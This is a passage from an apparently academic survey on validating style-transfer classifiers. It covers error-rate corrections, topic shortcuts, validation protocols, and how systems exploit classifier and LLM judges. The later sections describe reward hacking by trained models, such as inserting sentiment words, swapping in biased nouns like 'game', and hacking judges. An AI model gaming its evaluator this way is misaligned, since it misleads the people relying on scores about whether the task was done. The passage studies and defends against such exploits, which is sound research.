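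That explanation is less plausible for their Amazon results, because the systems transferred sentences both from positive to negative and from negative to positive. If the test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the limit for the pooled score is the average of the classifier's sensitivity to each, which equals its overall accuracy. That accuracy was 81.0%, but one system scored 89.2%, and with 1,000 outputs the difference is too large to be due to chance.

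The classifier probably found these outputs easier to label than real Amazon reviews. The system had learned from film reviews and only 1% of the Amazon training data. Li and colleagues observe that, with so little data, systems tend to fall back on the most typical words of the target style and neglect the content. The same system did better when they trained it on all the Amazon data, with its BLEU score against human rewrites rising from 11.3 to 34.1, but its style accuracy fell to 79.2%.

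Using the judge to select outputs can also push a score above the judge's usual sensitivity. Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, rewrote sentences in the style of science fiction, philosophy or gothic novels. Their classifier recognised 72% to 80% of real sentences, depending on the genre. It accepted 41.3% of all their system's outputs, but 84.1% when they used it to pick the best of 16 candidates for each sentence.

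Three doctoral students of English literature identified the intended style of the system's outputs only about 20% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On real sentences, they were correct about 80% to 88% of the time. Comparing the students with the classifier is not entirely fair to the system, because the classifier had no access to nouns, verbs or adjectives, while the subject matter strongly influenced the students. Still, these readers would clearly place far fewer than 84.1% of the outputs in the target style.

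Once sampling error and unequal error rates are ruled out, a score above the judge's sensitivity on natural text means that the judge performs differently on the outputs than on the text used to test it. The formula then cannot give the true transfer rate without error rates measured on the outputs.

### Whether the error rates carry over

All these calculations assume that the error rates measured on one kind of text also hold for the system's outputs. Lee and colleagues allow the proportion of good texts to differ between the two sets, but they assume that the judge accepts good texts at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for bad texts. They consider this reasonable because the same judge, with the same instructions, labels both sets.

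Using the same judge is not enough if the texts differ, because its error rates can vary with the texts. Fiedler found that when a language model judged biology answers, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In style transfer, *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) reports that its classifier accepted only 74.7% of human rewrites on Yelp and 43.2% on Amazon. The paper therefore does not treat classifier accuracy as a valid basis for comparison.

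Luo and colleagues' figures for Yelp show how much the assumption can matter. If their classifier's 95% accuracy on the corpus held for both transferred and untransferred outputs, a system with a true transfer rate of 90% would score 86.0%. But the classifier accepted 74.0% of human rewrites. If that were its sensitivity and its specificity stayed at 95%, the same system would score 67.1%.

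## Testing the classifier inside and outside its training domain

Rearranging the score equation gives the true transfer rate that a score implies:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose a system has a style accuracy of 75%, and its judge mislabels 5% of texts in either style when they come from its training corpus but 20% when they come from elsewhere. If the 5% error rate applies to the system's outputs, the true transfer rate is (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or about 78%. If the 20% rate applies, it is (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60, or about 92%.

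A score of 85% would imply a true rate of 89% with the first pair of error rates and 108% with the second. A rate of 108% is impossible, so on a large test set this score would rule out the 20% error rates. At a score of 75%, both pairs give possible true rates, so the choice between them depends on which pair was measured on text more like the system's outputs.

### Three kinds of test

A domain is a body of text with a common source, topic, period or language. In-domain validation tests the classifier on held-out text from its training corpus. Researchers usually shuffle the corpus before splitting it into training and test sets, so the two sets differ only by chance. The result shows how well the classifier tells apart the two style-labelled halves of that corpus.

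Out-of-domain validation tests the classifier on labelled text from another source, topic, period or language to see how much of what it has learned still works there. This may require no new labelling if another corpus already has suitable labels, such as star ratings from a different website.

On-output validation compares the classifier's labels with human labels on a sample of outputs from the systems under evaluation. It is the most expensive test because every new system needs new human labels, but it measures the error rates that belong in the equation.

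Style transfer outputs differ from both halves of the training corpus. A successful rewrite combines the style of one half with the topics and names of the other, and this combination may be rare in natural text. Outputs can also contain garbled phrases or be only partly converted to the new style.

### Topics and names as shortcuts

Training encourages a classifier to use any feature that separates the two halves of its corpus, even a feature that has nothing to do with style, which researchers call a shortcut. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) explains why held-out text does not expose shortcuts. If a corpus has a systematic gap, such as no positive reviews of horror films, a random split leaves the same gap in both the training and test data. The rule "horror means negative" then works equally well on both.

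Pang imagines a classifier that separates Dickens from modern fiction. The name "Oliver" appears so often in *Oliver Twist* that it is a strong sign of Dickens. A good modern version of "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success" would be "Oliver thought the gathering was successful". A simple system would be more likely to write "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", because Karl and LA are more typical of the modern corpus. The classifier may well reject the good version for containing "Oliver" and accept the one about Karl. Yet relying on the name would raise its accuracy on held-out sentences from Dickens.

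Korotkova, Del and Fishel (2018) encountered something similar in *Monolingual and Cross-lingual Zero-shot Style Transfer*. They trained a translation system on film subtitles, European Parliament debates and EU legislation, then used it to translate sentences from one source into the style of another. They judged the output with three classifiers, one for each source, with validation accuracies of 95% or 96%.

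When the system translated parliamentary sentences from German into English in subtitle style, the classifier accepted 14.0% of the outputs and 4.4% of ordinary human translations of the same sentences. The system had clearly changed something, because its 1,000 outputs contained 320 contractions such as "I'll", while the human translations contained none. When the system translated subtitles in parliamentary style, the classifier accepted 24.3% of the outputs and 8.1% of the human translations.

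Korotkova and colleagues concluded that their style classifier was "in fact, a domain classifier". Changing the style of a sentence about parliamentary business doesn't change its topic, and the topic alone may determine the classifier's label. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because contractions are only one sign of informality, and without human ratings of style we can't know how many of the rejected outputs were good.

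Removing names from the training text would stop a classifier from relying on "Oliver", but not from relying on topic in general. Gero and colleagues replaced proper nouns with a placeholder before training any of their genre classifiers. A classifier given only the remaining nouns, verbs and adjectives still identified the genre of 80% of sentences. One given the text without those words was right for 75%, and one given everything except proper nouns was right for 86%. Subject matter was therefore at least as useful to the classifier as grammar and function words.

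Pang suggests masking the content words that are specific to one corpus before training the judge. This should help when people agree that topic is not part of the style. But readers use topic too. The literature students in the study by Gero and colleagues took any mention of space as a sign of science fiction, so a gothic sentence rewritten in that genre was unconvincing if it still mentioned a vampire. If the true transfer rate is defined by readers' judgments, a judge that ignores content can introduce new errors. The instructions to human raters should specify whether topic counts as part of the style. Gero and colleagues also suggest using texts that differ in style but not much in content, such as parodies or the work of different authors in one genre.

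Recent work still has this problem. *RT-SFT* labels the two classes of its judges "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" instead of naming a style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* tested its author classifier more thoroughly by changing the content of the generated abstracts while keeping the requested author's style the same. Accuracy fell to chance or below for every system. As the paper points out, this could equally mean that the classifier does not recognise an author on an unfamiliar topic or that the systems cannot carry a style to a new topic.

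### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

One way to test for shortcuts is to have people change the style of a text and as little else as possible. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. They inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. The remaining edits are human-made style transfers, although they were collected to study classifiers.

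They then trained several classifiers on ordinary reviews and tested them on 488 held-out reviews and their edited versions. The table shows results for a support vector machine (SVM) trained on weighted word counts, a bidirectional LSTM (a neural network that takes word order into account), and BERT. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews | Youden's J |
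|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% | 0.31 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% | 0.35 |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% | 0.70 |
| SVM | about 19,000 | 87.8% | 60.9% | 0.49 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | about 19,000 | 86.3% | 68.0% | 0.54 |
| BERT | about 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% | 0.82 |

If we count every edited review as a successful rewrite, the accuracy on edited reviews is the judge's sensitivity, averaged over the two directions. The originals are untouched inputs, so the accuracy on them is the specificity for copies. If the smaller SVM judged the crowd workers as a style transfer system, they would score 51%, even though nearly all their rewrites succeeded. Based on its 80.0% accuracy on ordinary reviews, one would expect about 80%.

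The simpler classifiers had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors leave such words alone because they describe the film's genre, which stays the same whether or not the reviewer likes the film. In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted from the training reviews every passage that the editors had changed. The remaining text was compatible with either sentiment, but classifiers trained on it still labelled 57.8% (SVM) and 60.2% (LSTM) of intact reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did no better than guessing, and it also lost much less accuracy on edited reviews than the simpler classifiers did. One likely reason is that BERT had already been trained on a large and varied body of text, in which these associations may not have held.

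Gardner and colleagues tested BERT on 488 film reviews and on versions that researchers had edited. In one, "gags are copious" became "gags are hilarious". BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it labelled both versions correctly in only 77.8% of pairs. People who had not written the edits labelled a sample of at least 100 reviews about equally well, with 94.3% accuracy on originals and 93.9% on edited versions, so unclear edits do not explain most of BERT's extra errors.

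Edited reviews are also useful as training data. BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, reached 95.1% accuracy on the edited test reviews, compared with 86.1% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews. Part of this gain may come from learning what edited reviews look like, because BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But accuracy also rose on unedited reviews from Yelp and Amazon, so the model probably relied less on shortcuts too.

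Gardner and colleagues warn that such tests can show a classifier fails but cannot confirm that it works, because nobody can write every possible edit. The crowd workers also wrote coherent reviews that fully reversed the sentiment, so their edits do not test how a style transfer judge handles garbled or half-changed text.

### Text from other sources

The error rate outside the training domain depends heavily on which source is tested. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT classifier, trained on 3,400 ordinary film reviews, was 90.2% accurate on held-out film reviews, 85.3% on Yelp, 80.0% on Amazon and 79.3% on Twitter. The Amazon figure corresponds to the 20% error rate in the opening example. Testing only on Yelp would have given an out-of-domain error rate of about 15%.

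Accuracy does not always fall outside the training domain. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) studies classifiers that separate human from machine-written text, a different task that faces the same problem. It uses two collections, PAN CLEF and COLING, and reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF scored 96.94 on held-out text from that collection but 67.23 on COLING, and the other classifiers trained on it dropped by similar amounts. Classifiers trained on COLING lost little or nothing, scoring about 80 on their own collection and between 78.05 and 82.84 on PAN CLEF.

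The paper suggests that COLING is harder because it covers more generators, languages and domains, which would explain part of the drop in one direction. That variety may also have kept classifiers trained on COLING from relying on the quirks of a single source. A researcher who chose between the two training collections by in-domain F1 would have picked PAN CLEF, whose classifiers were much less consistent.

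A single out-of-domain test is a useful warning about shortcuts but a poor estimate of the classifier's error rate on the style transfer system's outputs. A Yelp system's outputs are closer to Yelp reviews than tweets are in some respects, such as vocabulary, and further away in others, such as grammar. There is no general rule for deciding which out-of-domain figure applies to them.

### Formality classifiers on system outputs

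Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, compared how formality classifiers perform on human-written text and on system outputs. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT (a multilingual version of BERT) and XLM-R, on formal and informal sentences in English. They then applied them to four languages. On human-written sentences, the classifiers had these F1 scores:

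| Classifier | English | Brazilian Portuguese | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90 | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| XLM-R | 90 | 90 | 86 | 89 |

The scores are high considering that the classifiers had no labelled examples in three of the languages. Machine-translating the English training data into the other languages lowered F1 by an average of 3 points, and machine-translating the test sentences into English lowered it by 9. Besides making ordinary mistakes, machine translation tends to make sentences more formal, which is a serious flaw when the classifier has to detect formality.

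Briakou and colleagues then ran the XLM-R classifier on the outputs of five formality transfer systems in each language. Crowd workers in earlier studies had rated the formality of these outputs from −3 (very informal) to +3 (very formal). The classifier was most reliable at the two ends of the scale and became less reliable towards the middle, where most of the outputs were.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier labels 95% of clearly formal or informal sentences correctly but only 70% of nearly neutral ones. If 10% of the sentences in a corpus are nearly neutral, its accuracy on that corpus is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 92.5%. If 60% of a system's outputs are nearly neutral, its accuracy on them is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 80%. Accuracy is lower on the outputs because more of them are nearly neutral, even though the classifier's accuracy on each kind of sentence is the same.

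Some of these errors come from the yes-or-no question rather than the classifier. A sentence that people rate as neutral is neither formal nor informal, so whether a label counts as wrong depends on where the line between the two is drawn. Briakou and colleagues recommend models that predict a degree of formality instead.

The second problem was that the classifier labelled sentences "formal" too often in Portuguese, French and Italian. When the task is to make informal sentences formal, this bias raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so it inflates the scores of weak systems most. The bias was hard to see from the classifier's F1 scores on human-written text in these languages, which were 86 to 90.

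Briakou and colleagues also reviewed earlier papers on formality transfer to see whether the classifier and human raters chose the same best system. They write that classifiers failed to identify the best system 59% of the time, but their table of papers does not quite support that figure. It lists nine evaluations with both a yes-or-no classifier and human ratings of style, and the classifier and raters disagreed in five of them (56%). Including two evaluations that used a graded model raises this to seven of eleven (64%).

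The exact percentage matters little with so few papers. Human ratings also have sampling error, so some disagreements may have been between nearly equal systems. Even so, these papers typically reported classifier accuracies of 80% to 90% on held-out text, which clearly wasn't enough to ensure that the classifier picked the system people preferred. Briakou and colleagues call it "unrealistic and potentially misleading" to validate a classifier on human rewrites instead of system outputs.

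Krishna and colleagues tested their judges on sentence pairs that included system outputs, but their accuracy figures should be read with care. For Hindi, they kept only the 316 of 1,000 pairs for which all three crowd workers chose the same sentence as more formal. The 684 they dropped probably included many pairs with similar formality, which are the hardest to judge. They also checked only whether the classifier scored the more formal sentence higher, which supports using it for relative accuracy but not for absolute accuracy.

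### A validation protocol

These findings suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to report a style accuracy score:

1. Write down what counts as success before labelling anything. The instructions should cover neutral text, nonsense and whether topic is part of the style.
2. Test the classifier on held-out text from its training corpus. A poor result is a reason to choose another classifier, but a good one is only a minimum requirement.
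3. Test it on text from elsewhere. If possible, include human rewrites together with their untouched originals, because this combination is good at exposing shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits.
4. Draw a random sample of outputs from every system and have people label them without seeing the classifier's verdicts or the systems' names. Keep the difficult cases in the sample.
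5. Report a confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect verdicts for each true label, for each of the three sets. Do this separately for each direction of transfer.

A task with two directions therefore needs six matrices. The next table summarises three invented matrices for a system that makes informal sentences formal and has a raw score of 75%.

| Test set | Truly formal texts accepted | Truly not formal texts rejected | True rate implied by a score of 75% |
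|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out corpus text | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 78% |
| Text from another source | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 92% |
| Labelled outputs | 126 of 140 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 70% |

The labelled outputs show that the raw score is too high, because the judge accepts 40% of the failed rewrites. The first two tests imply that it is too low, and averaging them would have made the estimate worse, since neither contains anything like an almost formal rewrite.

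When the tests disagree, evaluators should interpret the score using the error rates measured on labelled outputs, because only by labelling some outputs can they check whether the error rates from the other two tests apply to them. The other two tests are mainly useful for diagnosis. A classifier that does well on held-out text but badly on human rewrites has probably learned a shortcut, and its developers can try masking content words or adding edited examples to the training data.

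Samples of labelled outputs are usually small, which makes estimates from them imprecise. The specificity of 60% in the table was estimated from 60 failed rewrites, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points on either side. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 370 failed rewrites. Collecting enough failures is hardest for the best systems, because a random sample of 200 outputs from a system with a true rate of 90% contains only about 20.

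The labels also apply only to the systems whose outputs were labeled. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, the share of imitations that the classifier attributed to the intended novelist depended on which language model wrote them, and it was lowest for GPT with all three novelists. Labels for another model's imitations would not show whether GPT imitates worse or the classifier is less sensitive to its imitations. Existing labels also stop applying when developers retrain a system, especially if they use the classifier in training, because the new outputs may be shaped to score well on it.

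## How systems score well without changing the style

Developers often use style classifiers to train a style transfer model, pick its best version and choose among its candidate outputs. All three uses favour outputs that the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Error rates measured on a random sample of text may therefore not apply to these outputs.

Suppose that a system writes 16 candidates for each sentence and that 30% of all candidates are truly in the target style. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 accepts 34% of all candidates, of which 27 points are in the style and 7 are not. If the system returns an accepted candidate whenever there is one, it will have one for almost every sentence and score 99.9%. Selection raises the true transfer rate from 30% to 27/34, or about 79%, but the score is still 21 points too high. The classifier's specificity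 on the final outputs is close to 0, because the system chose nearly every bad output from the candidates that the classifier had already accepted.

A second judge with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would accept about 74% of these outputs, and correcting that score for the judge's error rates gives 79% again. If the second judge made the same mistakes as the first, it would accept nearly everything. Interpreting any style accuracy score therefore requires knowing how much the judge's mistakes overlap with those of the classifier that shaped the system.

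### Real sentences with the wrong content

A system can score well without changing the input's style even if the classifier makes no mistakes. The retrieval system that scored 96.0% on Yelp in the comparison by Luo and colleagues is RetrieveOnly, a baseline from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018). It removes the phrases that mark the old style from the input, then chooses a target-style sentence with similar remaining words. On formality it scored 91.3%, with a BLEU score of 0.4 against the human rewrites.

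Human raters also gave its outputs high marks for style, but the outputs are not rewrites of the input. A better style classifier would not catch this, so the evaluation has to check the content of the same outputs.

### Style words added to an unchanged input

*Expertise Style Transfer* (Cao, Shui and colleagues, 2020) studies rewriting between medical language for professionals and for the public. The text came from the Merck Manuals, which have a version for each audience, and the judges were fastText classifiers trained on the same corpus as the systems. From expert to lay language, the best existing system tested reached a style accuracy of 74.7%, while matching sentences from the real lay version scored 93.6%.

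Cao and colleagues then took one of the weakest systems, which had scored 11.7%, and added a component that encodes the definitions of medical terms. The new variant scored over 90%, with a BLEU score of about 20. But it had only learned to insert the word "doctors" into lay sentences and "eg" into expert ones, and it changed almost nothing else. They concluded that adding style-related words in front of the input is enough to get misleadingly high scores on the usual measures of style, content and fluency all at once.

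The easiest way to score well on both style and content is to make the smallest edit that changes the classifier's label. A single word with a large weight can be enough to flip the label, and the content score is highest when the other words stay the same.

Evaluators can use this trick as a baseline. They pick the word that most strongly predicts the target style, put it in front of every input and score the results. If these outputs score nearly as well as those of the system under evaluation, the style score gives little evidence that the system can rewrite anything.

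### Training against a classifier

Many systems learn directly from a classifier's output. DualRL, the system of Luo and colleagues, receives two rewards for each rewrite, the probability that a frozen TextCNN assigns to the target style and the probability that a second model can reconstruct the input from the rewrite. Training raises a weighted harmonic mean of the two. The classifier used for evaluation in the paper is also a TextCNN. DualRL scored 85.6% on Yelp, below several systems it was compared with. Using the same kind of classifier for training and evaluation therefore doesn't always inflate the score, but nothing in this setup prevents it from doing so.

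Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, show what can go wrong. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to minimise a weighted sum of losses:

L = λ_cls·L_cls + λ_sim·L_sim + λ_lang·L_lang + λ_adv·L_adv + λ_rec·L_rec

The first term falls when a style classifier gives the output a higher probability of being in the target style. The second falls when the output is closer in meaning to the input, and the third when it is more fluent. The fourth uses a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the system's outputs from real sentences, and falls when the discriminator classifies an output as real. The last keeps the model able to reproduce a sentence in its original style. The λs weight the terms.

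For the style term, the generator passes its word probabilities directly to the classifier. The training algorithm can then calculate how a small change in each word's probability would change the classifier's score, and adjust the probabilities accordingly. This calculation doesn't distinguish words that change the sentiment from words that merely tend to appear in reviews with that sentiment.

On Yelp, a version trained without the discriminator and the fluency reward learned to put a strong sentiment word first and change little else, as in "Great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress." Its style accuracy was 95.2%, but this fell to 58.4% when Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every output.

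Their final system scored 94.2%, and 88.2% after the same deletion. Some drop is normal, since a good rewrite may also begin with a sentiment word. On the full outputs, the two versions differed by only one point in style accuracy and had the same BLEU score, 20.7. The flawed version was less fluent, with a perplexity of 353 against 292, but several published systems in the comparison had perplexities at least as high.

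The Amazon experiment is more worrying because the exploit is harder to spot and carries over to another judge. In the training data, "game" appears 7,548 times in negative reviews and 58 times in positive ones. A version trained against a frozen classifier learned to replace nouns with such words. Its negative rewrite of a cook's praise was "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". The word "game" does not appear in the 500 positive test sentences, but it appears 291 times in this version's rewrites of them and once in human rewrites.

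The main judge was a fastText classifier and the reward came from a convolutional network, so their designs already differed. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT classifier to check whether the result depended on the type of judge.

| Outputs on Amazon | fastText judge | BERT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Final system | 62.2% | 57.6% |
| Version that swapped nouns | 83.2% | 70.4% |

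Using BERT as the classifier cut the noun-swapping version's lead over people from 40 points to 19, but the three sets of outputs ranked in the same order. All these classifiers were trained on reviews in which games were mostly bad, so changing the architecture did not remove the association. *Style or Content?* (2026) reproduces this cause in controlled experiments that vary how much content the styles share. Classifiers trained with little shared content do well only while content predicts the label.

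The remedy on Amazon was to keep updating the style classifier during training. The updated classifier learns to recognise real sentences in each style and to reject the system's current outputs. Once the system overuses "game", the word becomes a sign of a failed transfer and stops earning a reward. The final system still used it 26 times in its rewrites of positive reviews, far more than people did but less often than two published systems in the same comparison, which used it 55 and 69 times.

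Researchers still train style transfer systems on classifier rewards. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) combines a classifier reward with a second reward for vocabulary typical of the target style. The vocabulary reward can help a system learn how strongly to express a style, but on its own it would also reward pasting in typical words.

### Editing a hidden representation until the classifier flips

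Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, use a classifier when the system writes rather than when it learns to write. An encoder turns the sentence x into a list of numbers z, its hidden representation, and a decoder can turn z back into a sentence. A classifier C predicts the style from z. To transfer a sentence, the system looks for the representation z′ that is closest to z among those that C assigns to the target style y′. It moves in small steps:

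z* = z − w·∇L(C(z), y′)

Here L measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the target style, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest. Subtracting the gradient moves z towards the target style, and w sets the step size. The system repeats the step, trying larger values of w if necessary, until the prediction is within a set threshold of y′, and then decodes the result.

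Researchers who attack classifiers use almost the same procedure to find tiny changes that produce a wrong label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and say they want a real change of style. But the objective they optimize requires only the smallest change that makes the classifier assign the target style, so whether the style really changes depends on what the classifier has learned.

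One of their examples shows a partial failure. With a small w, the system kept both negations in "it isn't terrible, but it isn't very good either" and added "delicious" before "either". With a larger w, it changed the second half to "it is very good and delicious", which is a proper transfer. They also report failures in which the system picked up an irrelevant bias in the data or added useless phrases that matched the target style.

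The fastText judge in this paper is a separate model from C and takes words as input rather than hidden representations, but both were trained on the same labelled sentences. If "delicious" predicts a positive label in that corpus, C will push z towards sentences containing "delicious", and fastText will classify those sentences as positive for the same reason.

The method's results were mostly real. The classifier gave it 95.4% on Yelp, and people gave it the best style rating of the nine systems, 3.6 out of 5. But the classifier gave another system 93.4%, only two points lower, and people gave that system the worst style rating, 2.0.

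### What is left after detoxification

As developers remove most of the toxic text from a system's output, a growing share of the texts that a toxicity classifier still flags are not toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a language model that continues a given text. They combined three methods: removing toxic documents from the training data, discarding toxic outputs, and steering the model's hidden representations with a classifier, much as Wang and colleagues do.

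The measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score above 0.5 on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strongest combinations reduced this chance from 0.87 to 0.08 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 for harmless ones.

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. They oversampled texts with high Perspective scores and reweighted the ratings to compensate. The average human toxicity rating fell roughly in line with Perspective's scores. But among the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and after the strongest interventions they judged most of these texts not toxic.

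Much of this would happen even if the classifier's error rates never changed. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 180 toxic texts and 16 harmless ones, so 8% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts, the classifier flags 4 or 5 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so about 80% of its flags are wrong.

But the false alarms were not spread evenly. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer could lower the score further by making the model avoid the subject. The filtered models did become worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in African-American English. So when a detoxification system's style accuracy is already close to 100%, raising it further may not make the output any better for a reader.

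### Recent results with language models as judges

Large language models judge text better than a TextCNN, but training against them causes similar problems. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of small judges and then scored them with a much larger one. All the trained models eventually got very high scores from their own judges. When the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the larger judge's scores fell very low as training went on. When the small judge reasoned first, the larger judge's scores peaked higher and held up better, but they still declined in the end.

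*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language models given no examples were also easy to exploit when judging solutions to school mathematics problems. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, with nothing odd to alert a reader. Most exploits in style transfer so far have been obvious, like the stray "great" on Yelp, but there is no reason to expect a stronger system's exploits to be as easy to spot.

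### A judge with different data and a different design

The natural first safeguard is to use a judge that was not used to build the system. Giving the judge a different architecture is the easier part, but the Amazon results show that this is not enough. The judge also needs to be trained on different labelled text, preferably from a source without the same accidental associations, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

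Two classifiers trained on different labels may still share mistakes if they started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences to get 25 reward models, which score texts by how much people would like them. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. When one of them picked the best of several outputs, models from the same pretrained copy rated its choice more highly than models from the other copies did. Style classifiers built on the same copy of BERT may behave similarly, so a judge should start from a different pretrained model if possible.

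Developers also have to save the judging classifier for the final evaluation. If they compare twenty versions of a system and keep the one the classifier scores highest, its mistakes have influenced their choice, even though it was never used in training.

### Several judges

Requiring several judges to agree removes most of the mistakes they make independently. If three judges each wrongly accept 10% of failed rewrites, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1%. The requirement also rejects more good rewrites. If each judge accepts 90% of them, all three will accept only 73%. But if 5% of failed rewrites contain a cue that makes every judge accept them, at least 5% will still pass. A system trained against the group can then learn to produce that cue more often.

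Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern with groups of five reward models. Groups resisted exploitation better than single models, especially when the members came from different pretrained copies. But summarisation systems still learned to write summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality, because all the members made the same error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As a group grows, training converges on the system that is best by the members' average score. That is the system people want if the members' errors cancel out, but adding members doesn't remove a bias they share.

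### Scoring each sentence on style, content and fluency together

Copying the input fails on style and retrieving a sentence in the target style fails on meaning, but a system that mixes the two can get respectable average scores. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) built such a system in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. It copies some inputs and outputs a random sentence in the target style for the rest.

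Averages hide this because two very different systems can have the same average style and content scores. For example, System A copies five of ten inputs and returns random target-style sentences for the other five. System B rewrites five inputs perfectly and fails on both style and content for the other five.

| Outputs | Style | Content | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five copies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
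| A: five random sentences | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: five good rewrites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: five failures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two systems always produce fluent output. System A changes the style in half of its outputs and preserves the content only in the other half. System B does both in half of its outputs and neither in the rest. Both systems average 0.5 on style, 0.5 on content and 1 on fluency, so multiplying the averages gives each a score of 0.25. If we instead multiply the three scores for each sentence and then average the products, A gets 0 and B gets 0.5, which are the shares of inputs they rewrote successfully. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if success on one criterion is unrelated to success on the others.

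Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer therefore define a joint score J (not Youden's J):

J = average over all sentences of style(x) · similarity(x) · fluency(x)

Classifiers score style and fluency as 0 or 1, so an output that fails either one scores 0 overall. Similarity is a continuous score for closeness in meaning. The table compares J with the geometric mean of the average style, similarity and fluency scores on formality transfer. UNMT and DLSM were leading systems at the time, and STRAP is the paper's own system.

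| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

A system that returns every sentence unchanged scores slightly higher than both leading systems on the geometric mean, but far lower on J, which combines the criteria sentence by sentence. Only 3 of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer surveyed combined them this way when measuring absolute performance.

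J doesn't prevent systems from scoring well by just adding a style word. Liu and colleagues report a similarity score of 95.2 for the wedding dress sentence with "great" added to the front, and 81.9 for a proper rewrite, "this was my best stop in looking for a wedding dress". If the style and fluency classifiers accept both, J is higher for the version with the added word. The outcome then depends on whether the fluency classifier rejects that version.

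A joint score also measures only the criteria on its list. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), which trains a model to write scientific abstracts with requested properties, reports an output that was a single short sentence. It mentioned the right field, organism, method and so on, and it scored 8 out of 8 because none of the eight criteria covered whether the text was a proper abstract.

### Reading what the judge accepted

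Human spot checks can catch exploits that nobody designed a metric to detect. The most useful check is to read a random sample of accepted outputs next to their inputs, because exploits end up among the accepted outputs. A reader would notice the Yelp trick within a few sentences. If a sample of 100 contains no false acceptances, the true share of false acceptances among all accepted outputs is probably below about 3%.

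Two easy checks help detect words that raise the score without changing the style. Counting which words are much more common in the outputs than in human rewrites would have exposed "game" immediately. Readers can also delete a suspicious word and score the outputs again, as Liu and colleagues did.

Checking only accepted outputs says nothing about the good rewrites that the judge rejected, so it cannot give the judge's sensitivity.

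## How well classifier scores match human judgement

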